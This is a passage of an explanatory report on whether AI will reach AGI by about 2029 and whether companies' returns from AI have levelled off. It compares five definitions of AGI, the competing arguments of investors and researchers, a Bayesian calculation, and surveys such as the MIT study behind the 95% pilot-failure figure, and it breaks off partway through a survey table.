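# Will AI reach artificial general intelligence within a few years, or will its gains in business level off first?

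## What counts as AGI, and what counts as stalling

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most or all of the cognitive work people can do. Several companies are trying to build one, and some of their leaders expect to succeed before 2030. The same companies already sell general-purpose AI models to other businesses and to public bodies. This business is called enterprise AI. So far, progress toward AGI and progress in enterprise AI have not visibly moved together, though one might expect them to.

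VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists results that AI systems helped produce in ten days of November 2026. They include a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, and near-simultaneous proofs that separate major classes of algebraic problems by difficulty. People still chose the problems and supplied the first strategies. Yet many companies that pay for AI report little or no financial gain from it. One model's test scores show a similar gap. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, describes as closer to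 real office work.

What flat returns say about AGI depends on what one means by AGI, and on what exactly has gone flat.

### Models and agents

A general-purpose model starts out as a very large neural network that its developer trains to predict the next word of a text. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* relays an explanation from Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, of why this narrow training produces a broad tool. To predict text well, a model has to learn grammar and a good deal about the world, and people can then ask it for an open-ended range of things. A firm can use one model to draft letters, summarise contracts and write code, tasks that used to need separate programs.

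Developers then train the model further on tasks with easily checked answers, rewarding it when it gets them right. The consultancy BCG credits this method with large gains in mathematics and code. The method works poorly for questions like "is this the right product to launch?", because the answer only becomes clear once the product is on the market.

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, using tools such as a browser, spreadsheet or code editor and choosing each step after looking at the result of the last. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that OpenAI showed or said Astra could work as an agent to format a legal contract, lay out a printed circuit board and fill in a draft tax return from a wage statement. Companies use models both as chat assistants that answer staff questions and as agents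 that handle part of a process. According to BCG, software engineering is the furthest along, with models writing and testing much of the code while engineers still design the whole system, negotiate with stakeholders and take responsibility if it breaks. Models generally do not learn from the job as a new employee would, so someone has to give them the firm's documents or connect them to a store of notes they can search.

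That surrounding software can greatly affect results. On ARC-AGI-3, a test that drops an AI into unfamiliar environments without telling it the rules or the goal, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. So whether an AI has reached AGI depends partly on which version is being judged: the model in a standard set-up, the model in the best software anyone has built for it, or a model that nobody outside the laboratory can use. OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, came from the last kind. AGI Society points out that an internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and that Astra then formalised and verified it. Company returns, by contrast, reflect released models used within the routines each firm has built around them.

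### Five definitions of AGI

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said a few days later that AGI had arrived. Neither named a definition or a test, and AGI Society finds no generally accepted test. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, told the *Financial Times* that it was premature to declare AGI, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived years ago with the first language models. These people disagree about what "AGI" means at least as much as about what the machines can do.

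OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It does not specify which people these systems must outperform, or whether "most" refers to the number of tasks, the number of jobs or the money they pay. Unlike the cognitive definitions, it does not exclude physical work.

*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes the "Economic Turing Test" of Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. An agent does a job without revealing that it is an AI, and passes if the employer ends up hiring it. Mann would say that "transformative AI", a term Mann prefers to AGI, has arrived once agents can pass the test for half of all jobs, with each job weighted by money.

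Applying a definition of this economic kind requires evidence that AI is substituting for labour, which test scores do not supply. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under the family based on task performance. It did not hold under three others, and no verdict was possible under the economic family because the evidence on labour was missing. One author did all the scoring, and the models have since advanced considerably, so the individual verdicts may no longer hold, but the need for evidence of labour substitution does not depend on them.

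The charter defines AGI by whether a system outperforms people at most paid work, not by whether anyone profits from it. A system can meet that definition while companies are slow to buy it, or buy it and gain little. OpenAI now relies less on the definition than it did. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April 2026 give AGI less prominence than the charter did, and 吴 reports that Altman has called the term extremely vague.

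Legg wants a lower bar and a different test. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg defines "minimal AGI" as an AI that is able, at a minimum, to do "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". A bar set much higher, Legg argues, would exclude many human beings, whom we nonetheless credit with general intelligence. The test has two stages:

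- The AI takes a battery of perhaps thousands of cognitive tasks for which the testers know how people typically perform. One failure is enough to fail the whole test.
- If it passes, a team gets a month or two, or longer, to look inside the system and hunt for any cognitive task that people can typically do and it cannot. If the team finds one, the AI fails.

Under such rules, exceptional strength in one area cannot make up for a gap in another. When Legg gave the interview in December 2025, the gaps included learning new skills over an extended period, as people do in a new job, and reasoning about images, such as judging which of two cars is larger when one is further away. A rival test requires an AI to turn a modest stake into a million dollars. Legg called that test quite narrow. A trading algorithm might pass it without being able to do anything else.

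Legg places "full AGI" above minimal AGI. It covers everything human minds have achieved, including new physical theories and great symphonies. Demis Hassabis, Legg's co-founder at DeepMind, uses "AGI" only for something close to this upper level, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* describes the "Einstein Test" that Hassabis proposes, which checks whether a model trained only on what people knew in 1911 can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed four years later. Most people would fail this test. It requires a new theory rather than a proof of an existing conjecture, so the Riemann proof would not show that a model could pass. In September 2026 Legg and Hassabis, together with James Manyika of Google, launched the DeepMind Institute with an essay that defines AGI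 as a system showing all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain and says that today's systems still fail at some basic tasks.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, put a number on the idea. For them AGI has to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and they borrow their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human cognition that psychologists derived from about a century of test results. It gives ten domains:

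- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving them
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each counts for 10%, and only a total of 100% is AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%.

The scores for each domain are more informative than the totals. GPT-5 already had the full ten points for mathematics. The scale stops at what a well-educated adult can do, so no theorem AI has proved since then could add a point, and neither could a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. For storing long-term memories GPT-5 scored zero, as GPT-4 had. A system that was perfect in the other nine domains but could not retain what it learned would score 90% and would not be AGI. The equal weights favour breadth, and an employer would be unlikely to choose the same weights, because an assistant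 who forgot each day's instructions overnight would be hard to employ, however fast they could read. Hendrycks and colleagues say their score measures "human-level AI" rather than economy-level AI, and they warn that it does not directly predict automation or the spread of AI through the economy.

The fifth definition came from a contract. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, so the two companies needed some way to tell when AGI had arrived. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the clause through its versions. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that, under an undisclosed agreement from the previous year, OpenAI would reach AGI when it developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors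 were entitled. That was about $100 billion, a figure with no basis in any theory of intelligence. Fletcher and Khan ask how an AI would "generate" a profit in the required sense, and whether the AI itself would have to create the new value. They also suspect that such a threshold rewards both parties for delay and vagueness.

The threshold no longer has any contractual effect. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and the following February they said that the contractual definition and process had not changed. On 27 April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced new terms. OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models through 2032. Willison reads this as the end of the AGI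 clause. Brockman's remarks in September support that reading. He said that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. The $100 billion test is still useful as the purest example of a business definition.

| Definition | What would count as proof | Are business results part of the test? |
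|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Beating people at most economically valuable work, with little supervision | In part: performance at paid work counts, but adoption and profit do not |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Passing every ordinary cognitive task, including those a team of testers hunts for | No |
| Hassabis's AGI | The full range of human cognitive abilities, up to a new theory of physics | No |
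| Hendrycks and colleagues' score | 100% across ten cognitive domains | No |
| Reported Microsoft–OpenAI threshold (defunct) | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit | Yes, and nothing else is |

A system could easily pass both of Legg's stages for minimal AGI and still fail the profit test. If it cost more to run than a clerk's wage, few firms would buy it. If it were cheap but three rival laboratories reached the same point within months of each other, competition would push the price down towards the running cost, and most of the benefit would go to customers. Legg doesn't expect minimal AGI to cause upheaval automatically either, since a typical person would not invent the successor to quantum theory. The reverse is just as possible, since a company could earn $100 billion from chatbots that still cannot learn a new job.

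Small changes in how AGI is defined can greatly affect whether a model qualifies. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asks whether an AI is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do on a computer, and judges Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" there. He concedes that this leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. BCG requires virtuoso-level ability across everything human minds can do, which it says others call superintelligence, and concludes that no such technology exists. Mollick and BCG could reach these different verdicts while agreeing on every fact about the model.

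Forecast dates can be ambiguous too. Legg has found that people who disagree about when AGI will come are often using different definitions, and sometimes expect much the same events. In this report, "within a few years" means by about the end of 2029. Legg's own forecast is for minimal AGI and uses 2028, but "by 2028" can mean before that year starts or before it ends. Hassabis said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away, which 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) gives as 2028 or perhaps 2029. His forecast falls within this report's window, but it is for a more demanding kind of AGI than Legg's. A claim based on a forecast or contract that uses a different year has to include that year.

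### Four things "stalling" can mean

"Enterprise AI is stalling" sounds like a single claim. People use it for at least four, and each needs its own evidence.

Stalling can mean that fewer firms are adopting AI. This is a claim about diffusion, which is the spread of a technology through firms and the changes to work that it requires. The usual measure is the share of firms that say they use AI. A fall in that share would be a real decline in adoption, but a fall in the number of new adopters might only mean that most firms have already joined, as eventually happens with any successful technology. The measure is also crude, because a firm where three people use a chatbot to edit emails counts the same as one that has handed its invoicing to AI agents.

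Stalling can also mean that companies go on using AI but the returns per firm level off at some modest saving. This report calls that the enterprise ceiling. The evidence for it would be in the costs, revenue and profit of firms that use AI. BCG's description of software engineering shows how a ceiling could form while the models keep improving. If writing code takes two-fifths of an engineer's week, a model that did it instantly and for free would save only that two-fifths until the firm found a way to change the rest of the job.

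A harsher claim is that the models fail at the work itself, however well the firm is organised. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) describes a shop in San Francisco that an AI ran on its own. The AI fell behind with the rent, approved leave requests uncritically and lost $62,000 in four months. That is one shop, and new shops run by people lose money too. Better evidence comes from giving many AI systems the same tasks and judging the results, as AutomationBench does for office processes and the Remote Labor Index does for freelance projects.

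Finally, an investor who talks of stalling may mean that AI companies' revenue has stopped growing. Revenue measures what customers pay, which can differ greatly from what they gain, and it combines spending by businesses and individual subscribers. It also depends on price, so if prices halve while use doubles, revenue stays flat.

Any of these can be true without the others. If more firms take up AI next year and each spends more on it, but none can show a profit from it, adoption and AI companies' revenue would grow while returns per firm stayed flat. The models might improve at paid work every month while the share of firms using them stayed at half, because the other half's customers or regulators would not accept AI. Returns could also rise with no new adopters, if existing users learned to reorganise their work around the models they already had.

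Some of the four claims also matter more than others to the definitions of AGI. Failure at the work itself is direct evidence that AI has not met OpenAI's definition, at least while the failures cover a large part of paid work. It is also evidence that AI has not met Legg's definition whenever the failure is at a cognitive task that ordinary people can do. Flat revenue would matter only to the old profit threshold. None of the five definitions mentions the share of firms that adopt AI or the returns they get from it, so these are at most indirect evidence about AGI, as clues to what the models can or cannot do.

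## Whether limited gains in business imply anything about AGI

Suppose companies that use AI save a modest amount and then stop gaining. People disagree about what this would imply for AGI. Some think AI companies would then have to reach AGI, because nothing less would pay for their data centres. Others take the small gains as a sign that the models lack something important. Still others expect gains to come slowly over decades however capable the models become, in which case small gains today reveal little about AGI. Returns could also stay low until AI's work reaches a certain quality and then climb steeply.

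### If only AGI can repay the spending

In October 2025 David Cahn, in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, wrote that "nothing short of AGI" would justify the investments that companies were proposing for the next decade. Cahn is a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Ordinary uses of AI will not earn enough to repay the planned spending.
2. Investors and AI companies would not commit the money unless they expected something to repay it.
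3. So they must be aiming for AGI.

The conclusion is about what companies are aiming for. To turn it into a forecast, one would have to add that things people pursue at this price tend to arrive, and Cahn does not add that. The essay contrasts a "market-implied" probability of AGI, which one could read off total spending on data centres, with a "science-implied" probability, which comes from researchers' reasoning. In late 2025 the two seemed to be moving apart, with spending plans growing while prominent researchers pushed their dates back. (Some, including Hassabis, have since moved them forward again.)

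Investors' need for AGI to recover their money doesn't make AGI more likely, but their spending might. More spending brings AGI closer if the main requirements are computing power, data and training, but may delay it if a new scientific idea is needed. Cahn worries about the second case because high salaries draw researchers out of doctoral programmes, laboratories reward work that produces results within one to three years, and most of the money goes into scaling up language models.

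Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, make a more careful inference from spending. They assume that firms build data centres until the last one only just earns its cost. In their model, the amount of capital a firm wants is proportional to how productive that capital is. A jump in productivity therefore leaves the firm with too few data centres, and investment surges. The size of the surge shows how big a jump the firm expects. Productivity in the AI sector would have to rise about 2.7-fold to justify the 2027 spending that Wachter and Wachter estimate for five large technology companies.

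That figure reflects what firms appear to believe, and firms can be wrong. It is also some way short of AGI. With no further jumps, it would add about five percentage points to economic growth between now and 2030, which is large compared with most economists' estimates but far from AI doing most paid work. The paper's more dramatic scenarios, including one called "singularity", need further jumps of the same size. Wachter and Wachter give these a 50% chance each year for two years, but they chose that number to represent maximum uncertainty rather than deriving it from the spending.

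Their smallest scenario also casts doubt on the claim that only AGI could repay the money, at least for spending through 2027. A reader made a similar objection in a comment on Cahn's essay. The world pays roughly $55 trillion a year in wages and produces about $110 trillion of output. If AI agents well short of AGI cut the wage bill by 1% and raised output by 3%, the gain would be nearly $4 trillion a year. But most of this might go to the companies using AI, and data centres have to be paid for out of what AI companies can charge. Still, Cahn (2026) has moved closer to the reader's view, writing in *AI’s $1.5T Question* that by July 2026 AI coding had given the industry a clearer path to earning its money back, even though it had more to earn back.

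A company's spending is also not a reliable guide to what its leaders believe about AGI. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks a "country of geniuses in a data center", or AI that matches Nobel Prize winners and can do digital work, could exist within one to two years. Yet Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's spending plans are more cautious than those of the largest cloud companies, because even a small error in predicting when revenue will arrive could ruin the company.

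A company that needs AGI can also adopt a less demanding definition of it. AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* points out that AI companies have enormous incentives to declare some near-future system to be AGI. Investors can do this too. Cahn (2025), in *AI in 2026*, predicted that 2026 would be a year of delays for AGI. But *2026*, an essay on the website of his own firm, Sequoia Capital, announced that AGI was "here, now" because agents that can work through long tasks are "functionally AGI". The two essays do not necessarily disagree about what the agents can do.

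### If a capable AI would already have the job

The enterprise ceiling looks quite different to someone who starts from how readily firms take on people. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, calls the appeal to slow diffusion "cope", a comforting excuse for models that cannot do the work. The reasoning in Patel (2025), *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, is roughly this:

1. A firm would find it easier to take on an AI with a skilled worker's full abilities than to take on a person.
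2. Firms take on skilled people all the time, at great expense.
3. Firms have not taken on AI on anything like that scale.
4. So today's AI does not have a skilled worker's full abilities.

Patel gives several reasons for the opening premise. An AI could read a company's entire archive of messages and documents in minutes, and its copies could share what each had learned. Hiring people is risky because employers struggle to tell good applicants from bad ones, whereas a firm that had vetted one copy of a model could run as many more copies as it liked. Patel also borrows the writer Steven Byrnes's comparison with skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants, who join an economy straight away. AGI could do whatever they do to manage it.

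Patel put the argument to Amodei in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei answered with the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He said a developer at a large company can set it up as easily as one at a start-up, but start-ups adopt such products many months earlier. The large company's lawyers have to approve the purchase, and the product has to pass security and compliance checks. Executives then have to justify spending perhaps $50 million and plan how 3,000 developers will start using it.

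Amodei sells the product, but the comparison is a good one. Both firms are buying the same product, so the AI's limitations cannot explain why one firm is months behind the other. But it cannot account for a delay of decades, or for the whole gap between what firms spend on AI and what they pay their staff.

The security checks raise a further problem for the comparison with people. In *Dwarkesh Patel is WRONG about the "Output Gap"*, daveshap (2025) writes that security teams fear an agent with the wrong permissions could read every email on a company's server. Patel lists nearly the same ability, reading everything within minutes, as an advantage. It makes an AI quick to train, but it also makes security teams wary of giving it access. An immigrant engineer also arrives in an economy with employment contracts, references and liability rules designed for people. According to daveshap, there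 were no industry standards for deploying autonomous agents in late 2025, and this halted most boardroom discussions of them.

Even if Patel is right about all of this, the conclusion concerns the models that firms can buy today and does not settle when AGI will arrive. Amodei told Patel that he did not believe "we're basically at AGI", and that if the country of geniuses existed, everyone in Washington would know. He thought it was one to three years away, a hunch he held at about 50%. A reader commenting on the Dwarkesh Podcast website likewise wrote that reasonable people who expect AGI soon do not say that it is already here.

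The reader also cited Claude Code as a reason to doubt that models that produce little value must have little ability. Models were much less useful to programmers through an ordinary chat window, and it took serious engineering to build the software that made them good coding agents. Before that software existed, an observer might have concluded that the models were useless for coding. Observers could be making the same mistake now about other work for which nobody has built equivalent software.

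Concluding that AGI is distant, and not just absent today, requires an estimate of how long the missing abilities will take to arrive. In December 2025, Patel thought that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years, and expected AGI within a decade or two. Patel's essay defines AGI as the ability to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs completely. These estimates may prove right, but they rest on a judgement about AI research, and slow uptake does not directly support them.

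Patel comes closer in another remark, that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. If usefulness were growing slowly and steadily, extrapolating from it would give a late date for AGI. But Patel measures usefulness largely by AI companies' revenue, which the essay put four orders of magnitude below what human-level AI would earn. Anthropic's revenue alone then rose from an annual rate of $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion by May 2026, as Evans (2026) reports in *31 June 2026*. Someone who relied on that measure in December 2025 should have shortened their timeline since.

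### If gains come slowly whatever the models can do

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University expect the effects of AI to take decades. They write a newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, named after the essay in which they set out this view. Their reasoning bears on the enterprise ceiling as follows:

1. Better models raise output only after people have built products around them, learned to use the products and reorganised their work.
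2. These steps take place at the speed of people and institutions.
3. So gains will be small for years whether AGI is near or far, and small gains are not evidence for either.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on the essay, Narayanan divides the path into four stages. First, researchers develop a method, such as the large language model. A laboratory breakthrough completes only this stage. A company then turns the method into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Next, early adopters find uses for the product, perhaps making simple apps for themselves. The last stage is adaptation, when organisations and sometimes laws change.

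On this view, access is a poor measure of progress. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day, according to AI as Normal Technology. Surveys by the American Medical Association found that 11% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2023, and 12% in 2024. Those figures are now old, but the causal claim does not depend on them, and AI as Normal Technology applies it in both directions. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025 and interest in the essay surged, AI as Normal Technology called this strange, since it had never predicted that capability would stop improving.

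Their favourite precedent is the electrification of factories, which the economist Paul David used in *The Dynamo & the Computer* (1990) to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. In a steam-powered mill, a single engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the motion to the machines. The first factories to electrify replaced the engine with one giant motor, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly. They kept the shafts and belts, and gained little.

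The large savings came when each machine had its own small motor. Without heavy shafts overhead, a building could be lighter and have only one storey. Owners could place machines in the order in which materials moved, and could service one section without stopping the rest. Engineers understood most of this by 1900. But it made no sense to scrap steam plants that still worked, so the best electric factories appeared first in industries with booming demand, such as tobacco and transport equipment. DeLong estimates in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* that the full reorganisation of factories came nearly half a century after the invention of the dynamo in the 1870s.

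Electric motors had brought only small gains by 1900, yet they were a powerful technology. That precedent doesn't prove that AI's gains are merely late. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) contrast technologies that have long-lasting effects on growth with the light bulb, which stopped raising output per hour once everyone had it. If returns from AI level off, firms may not yet have reorganised around it, as was the case with motors in 1900, or they may already have had most of the benefit. The second explanation fits better where firms have used AI seriously for years and changed their work around it than where they have only handed out chatbots.

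A motor could not redesign the mill, but an AI that could do most cognitive work could presumably plan its own introduction, rewrite the firm's old software and train the staff. Whether it would avoid the usual delay depends on what causes the delay.

Some of the causes look removable. An agent that uses a screen and keyboard as well as a person does can work with the software a firm already has, so the firm may have less to scrap than the owner of a steam mill did. The agent could also work out the new arrangement of tasks, the office equivalent of the one-storey factory, which took manufacturers decades to put into practice. Even today, some of the obstacles lie more in setting AI to a task than in the task itself. Amodei told Patel that an old program might need rewriting before Claude Code could work with it, and that the model could do the rewriting but somebody first had to tell it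 to.

Permission is a harder obstacle to overcome. AI as Normal Technology gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on technology from the middle of the last century despite its obvious drawbacks. A more intelligent model would not change who is allowed to replace that technology. The essay also argues that an AI could not do everything a medical researcher does unless society let it run large experiments on people, which society should not and will not allow. From this it concludes that OpenAI's definition of AGI, outperforming people at most economically valuable work, describes the state of the world and could not be tested on a system in a laboratory. If that reading is right, slow diffusion delays AGI itself, or at least delays confirmation of it.

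Self-installing AI would probably be a partial exception, spreading quickly in marketing or software and slowly in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor are more sceptical, doubting that agents will ever be "drop-in replacements" for workers that let firms skip careful evaluation and integration. But AI might also spread through new companies instead of established ones. Electric factories appeared first where industries were expanding, and an AI able to run most of a business could help new companies take customers from old ones that never reorganised. Cahn saw early signs of this in late 2025: big enterprises were struggling to introduce AI themselves, while many of the best AI start-ups earned over $1 million per employee. A survey of established firms would largely miss gains made by new companies.

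All of this assumes that laboratories can build AGI while the rest of the economy adopts AI slowly. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* asks whether AGI instead "can't be developed in an ivory tower". If models have to learn from use in real firms, slow adoption would also slow gains in capability. Small gains in business would then be some evidence against early AGI, whether or not today's models are good enough to hire.

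### If gains jump once the quality is high enough

Patel is pessimistic about the near term, but thinks the effect could be "quite explosive" once models match the most able people, who produce a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work. Economists use the term O-ring production, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, for work in which one faulty part can ruin the whole. In such work, a nearly perfect job is worth far more than a fairly good one. A reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast applies the idea to AI research, arguing that automating all of a researcher's job would be massively more valuable than automating 90% to 99% of it.

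The argument can be put in terms of checking:

1. Until an AI is reliable enough, a person has to check everything it produces.
2. Checking uses up most of the time that the AI saves.
3. So savings stay small while quality improves, then grow quickly once firms can stop checking.

This invented example shows how this could work. A task takes a person 60 minutes. Checking the AI's version takes 45 minutes, and if it is wrong, the person does the task from scratch. If nobody checks, each wrong answer eventually takes ten hours to fix. The cost of running the AI is small enough to ignore.

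| How often the AI is right | Average time with checking | Average time without checking | Best available saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 60 minutes | 150 minutes | None |
| 90% | 51 minutes | 60 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 95% | 48 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 99% | about 46 minutes | 6 minutes | 54 minutes |

Going from 75% to 90% saves nine minutes, while going from 90% to 99%, a smaller increase, saves another 45. A firm whose AI had reached 90% might well report, accurately, that its gains had levelled off at a modest saving.

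AI as Normal Technology denies that any level of capability will have sudden effects on the economy, partly because products become good enough to automate most tasks at very different times in different sectors and jobs. In the invented example, if an unnoticed error lost the firm 100 hours instead of ten, the firm would have to keep checking until the AI was right more than 99% of the time. Steep rises in a thousand occupations, spread over twenty years, would add up to a gradual rise in the national figures.

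So the dispute is largely about whether the thresholds lie close together. They could if one missing ability holds AI back in many jobs at once, and Patel thinks continual learning is such an ability, but they may be far apart if each job has its own obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that thresholds exist and are developing a project to detect when agents cross them. AI as Normal Technology describes such thresholds as "necessary but not always sufficient" for large effects.

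One weakness of the threshold argument is that flat returns alone cannot disprove it. However long they last, someone can say that AI's quality is not yet high enough. Testing the argument requires a separate measure of quality, such as the share of paid projects on which AI matches a professional. If that share became very high and firms that were free to stop checking AI's work still gained little, the argument would have failed.

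### Putting a number on the disagreement

A short calculation shows how much depends on these arguments. Imagine someone who, before looking at business returns, gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2029. They think that flat returns at this stage are 60% likely if AGI is coming by then, and 80% likely if it is not. Out of 100 possible worlds, AGI is on its way in 40, and 24 of those have flat returns. Of the other 60 worlds, 48 have flat returns. That makes 72 worlds with flat returns, and AGI arrives in 24 of them. Bayes' rule, which gives the general method for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts the same sum like this:

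P(AGI | flat returns) = (0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.33

The probability of AGI falls from 40% to 33%. If flat returns were instead 20% likely when AGI is coming, and the other likelihood stayed the same, they would occur in 8 of the 40 worlds with AGI and 48 of the 60 without it. The probability would then fall to 8 in 56, or 14%. If flat returns were 80% likely whether or not AGI is coming, the probability would stay at 40%.

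Most of the dispute is about the probability that returns would look flat now if AGI were about three years away. Someone who expects smooth progress, and expects firms to pay for each new ability as it appears, should choose a low figure, because systems three years short of AGI should already be earning their users a lot of money. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of diffusion implies a figure close to 80%, as does a sharp threshold that models have yet to cross. Amodei's position also implies a fairly high figure, since he told Patel that the trillions in revenue might come one or two years after the technology, or conceivably five. Cahn's argument could raise the figure above 80%, but only if disappointing returns led companies to put more money into AGI and the extra money helped produce it.

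The less likely someone thinks flat returns would be given AGI, the more a surge in returns should raise their probability of AGI. If flat returns are 20% likely given AGI and 80% likely without it, a clear surge would raise that probability from 40% to 73%. If the 20% were 60% instead, the surge would raise it to 57%. A sceptic who treats flat returns as powerful evidence against AGI but would dismiss a surge as hype is inconsistent.

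The calculation can easily count the same evidence more than once. A forecaster who says 40% today has probably heard that many companies are disappointed with AI. If so, the 40% already includes that evidence and should not fall again. Five surveys of similar firms don't justify five reductions either, because they mostly record the same fact. Applying the milder update five times would lower 40% to about 14%, but that treats the surveys as independent. Business returns also matter here mainly as evidence of what models cannot do. Where someone has tested the models directly on the same kind of work, the test results should change the probability much more than flat returns do.

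## What companies report in surveys and accounts

The claim that companies' gains from AI have levelled off rests mainly on three surveys, from MIT, McKinsey and PwC, and on a comparison of profit margins. The MIT study is the most famous and least reliable of these.

### The 95% figure

In July 2025 Aditya Challapally and three co-authors released *The GenAI Divide*, a report for NANDA, a project on AI agents at MIT's Media Lab. The next month Fortune (2025) reported that about 5% of companies' AI pilots (limited trials run before deciding whether to adopt a tool) were rapidly increasing revenue, while the vast majority had little or no measurable effect on profit and loss. The headline, that 95% of pilots were failing, spread widely and contributed to a fall in technology shares. Three days later a second Fortune article (2025) said investors had read the report as an indictment of AI as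 a whole, which was not quite what the research had found.

The 95% comes from a chart of how far companies had got with custom AI tools, meaning tools built or bought for one specific task. In a critical episode, the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) says that 60% of all the organisations surveyed had looked into such tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had gone on to use a tool successfully. The 95% without a successful custom tool therefore includes the 80% that had never tried one. Of those that ran a pilot, a quarter succeeded.

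They also had to meet a demanding standard. A tool counted as a success only if it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit within six months, and the authors defined neither word. A tool that broke even counted as a failure, as did one on course to pay for itself in month ten. The projects used models from 2024.

General-purpose chatbots did better. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) points out that 80% of companies had looked into general-purpose models and 40% had taken them past the pilot stage. Staff at over 90% of the companies regularly used such tools for work, which Wiblin's written summary misstates as 90% of staff. Challapally and colleagues gave this little weight, arguing that chatbots mostly make individuals more productive and do not change profit and loss.

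Fortune described a study of 150 interviews, 350 survey responses and 300 public deployments. Wiblin found 52 interviews and 153 survey responses in the report, and thinks the 5% comes from the interviews alone. If so, the 5% represents two or three companies. With three successes out of 52, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to about 16%. But Wiblin's own figure of a quarter is no more reliable, because it would mean two or three companies out of about ten.

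Wiblin also objects that all four authors were working on AI agent systems, which the report recommends as the remedy. That gave them a reason to describe existing tools as failing, though it does not make their numbers wrong.

The study is too small to show whether pilots were going well or badly. Later work cites it anyway. *EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026), a paper about measuring AI's value in firms, repeats the study's headline figure that about 95% of pilots had no measurable effect. PwC's survey report links to the study next to its advice that isolated AI projects often fail to deliver measurable value. These citations don't confirm the study's finding, because they rely on the same few companies.

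### What managers say about profit

The consultancy McKinsey has the most useful series of surveys, because it asks similar questions every year. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results, a year after *The state of AI in 2025* (McKinsey, 2025). *Leading through uncertainty in the age of AI* (PwC, 2026) reports the accountancy firm's survey of chief executives. The Wall Street Journal cites a survey by the Wharton business school with more positive results.

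| Survey | Who answered, and when | What counted as a gain | Share reporting one |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, 2025 | People at all levels, June–July 2025 (1,753 at organisations using AI) | Any contribution to operating profit | 39% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, for McKinsey | 1,719 people at all levels in 97 countries, May–June 2026 | Any contribution to operating profit | 37% |
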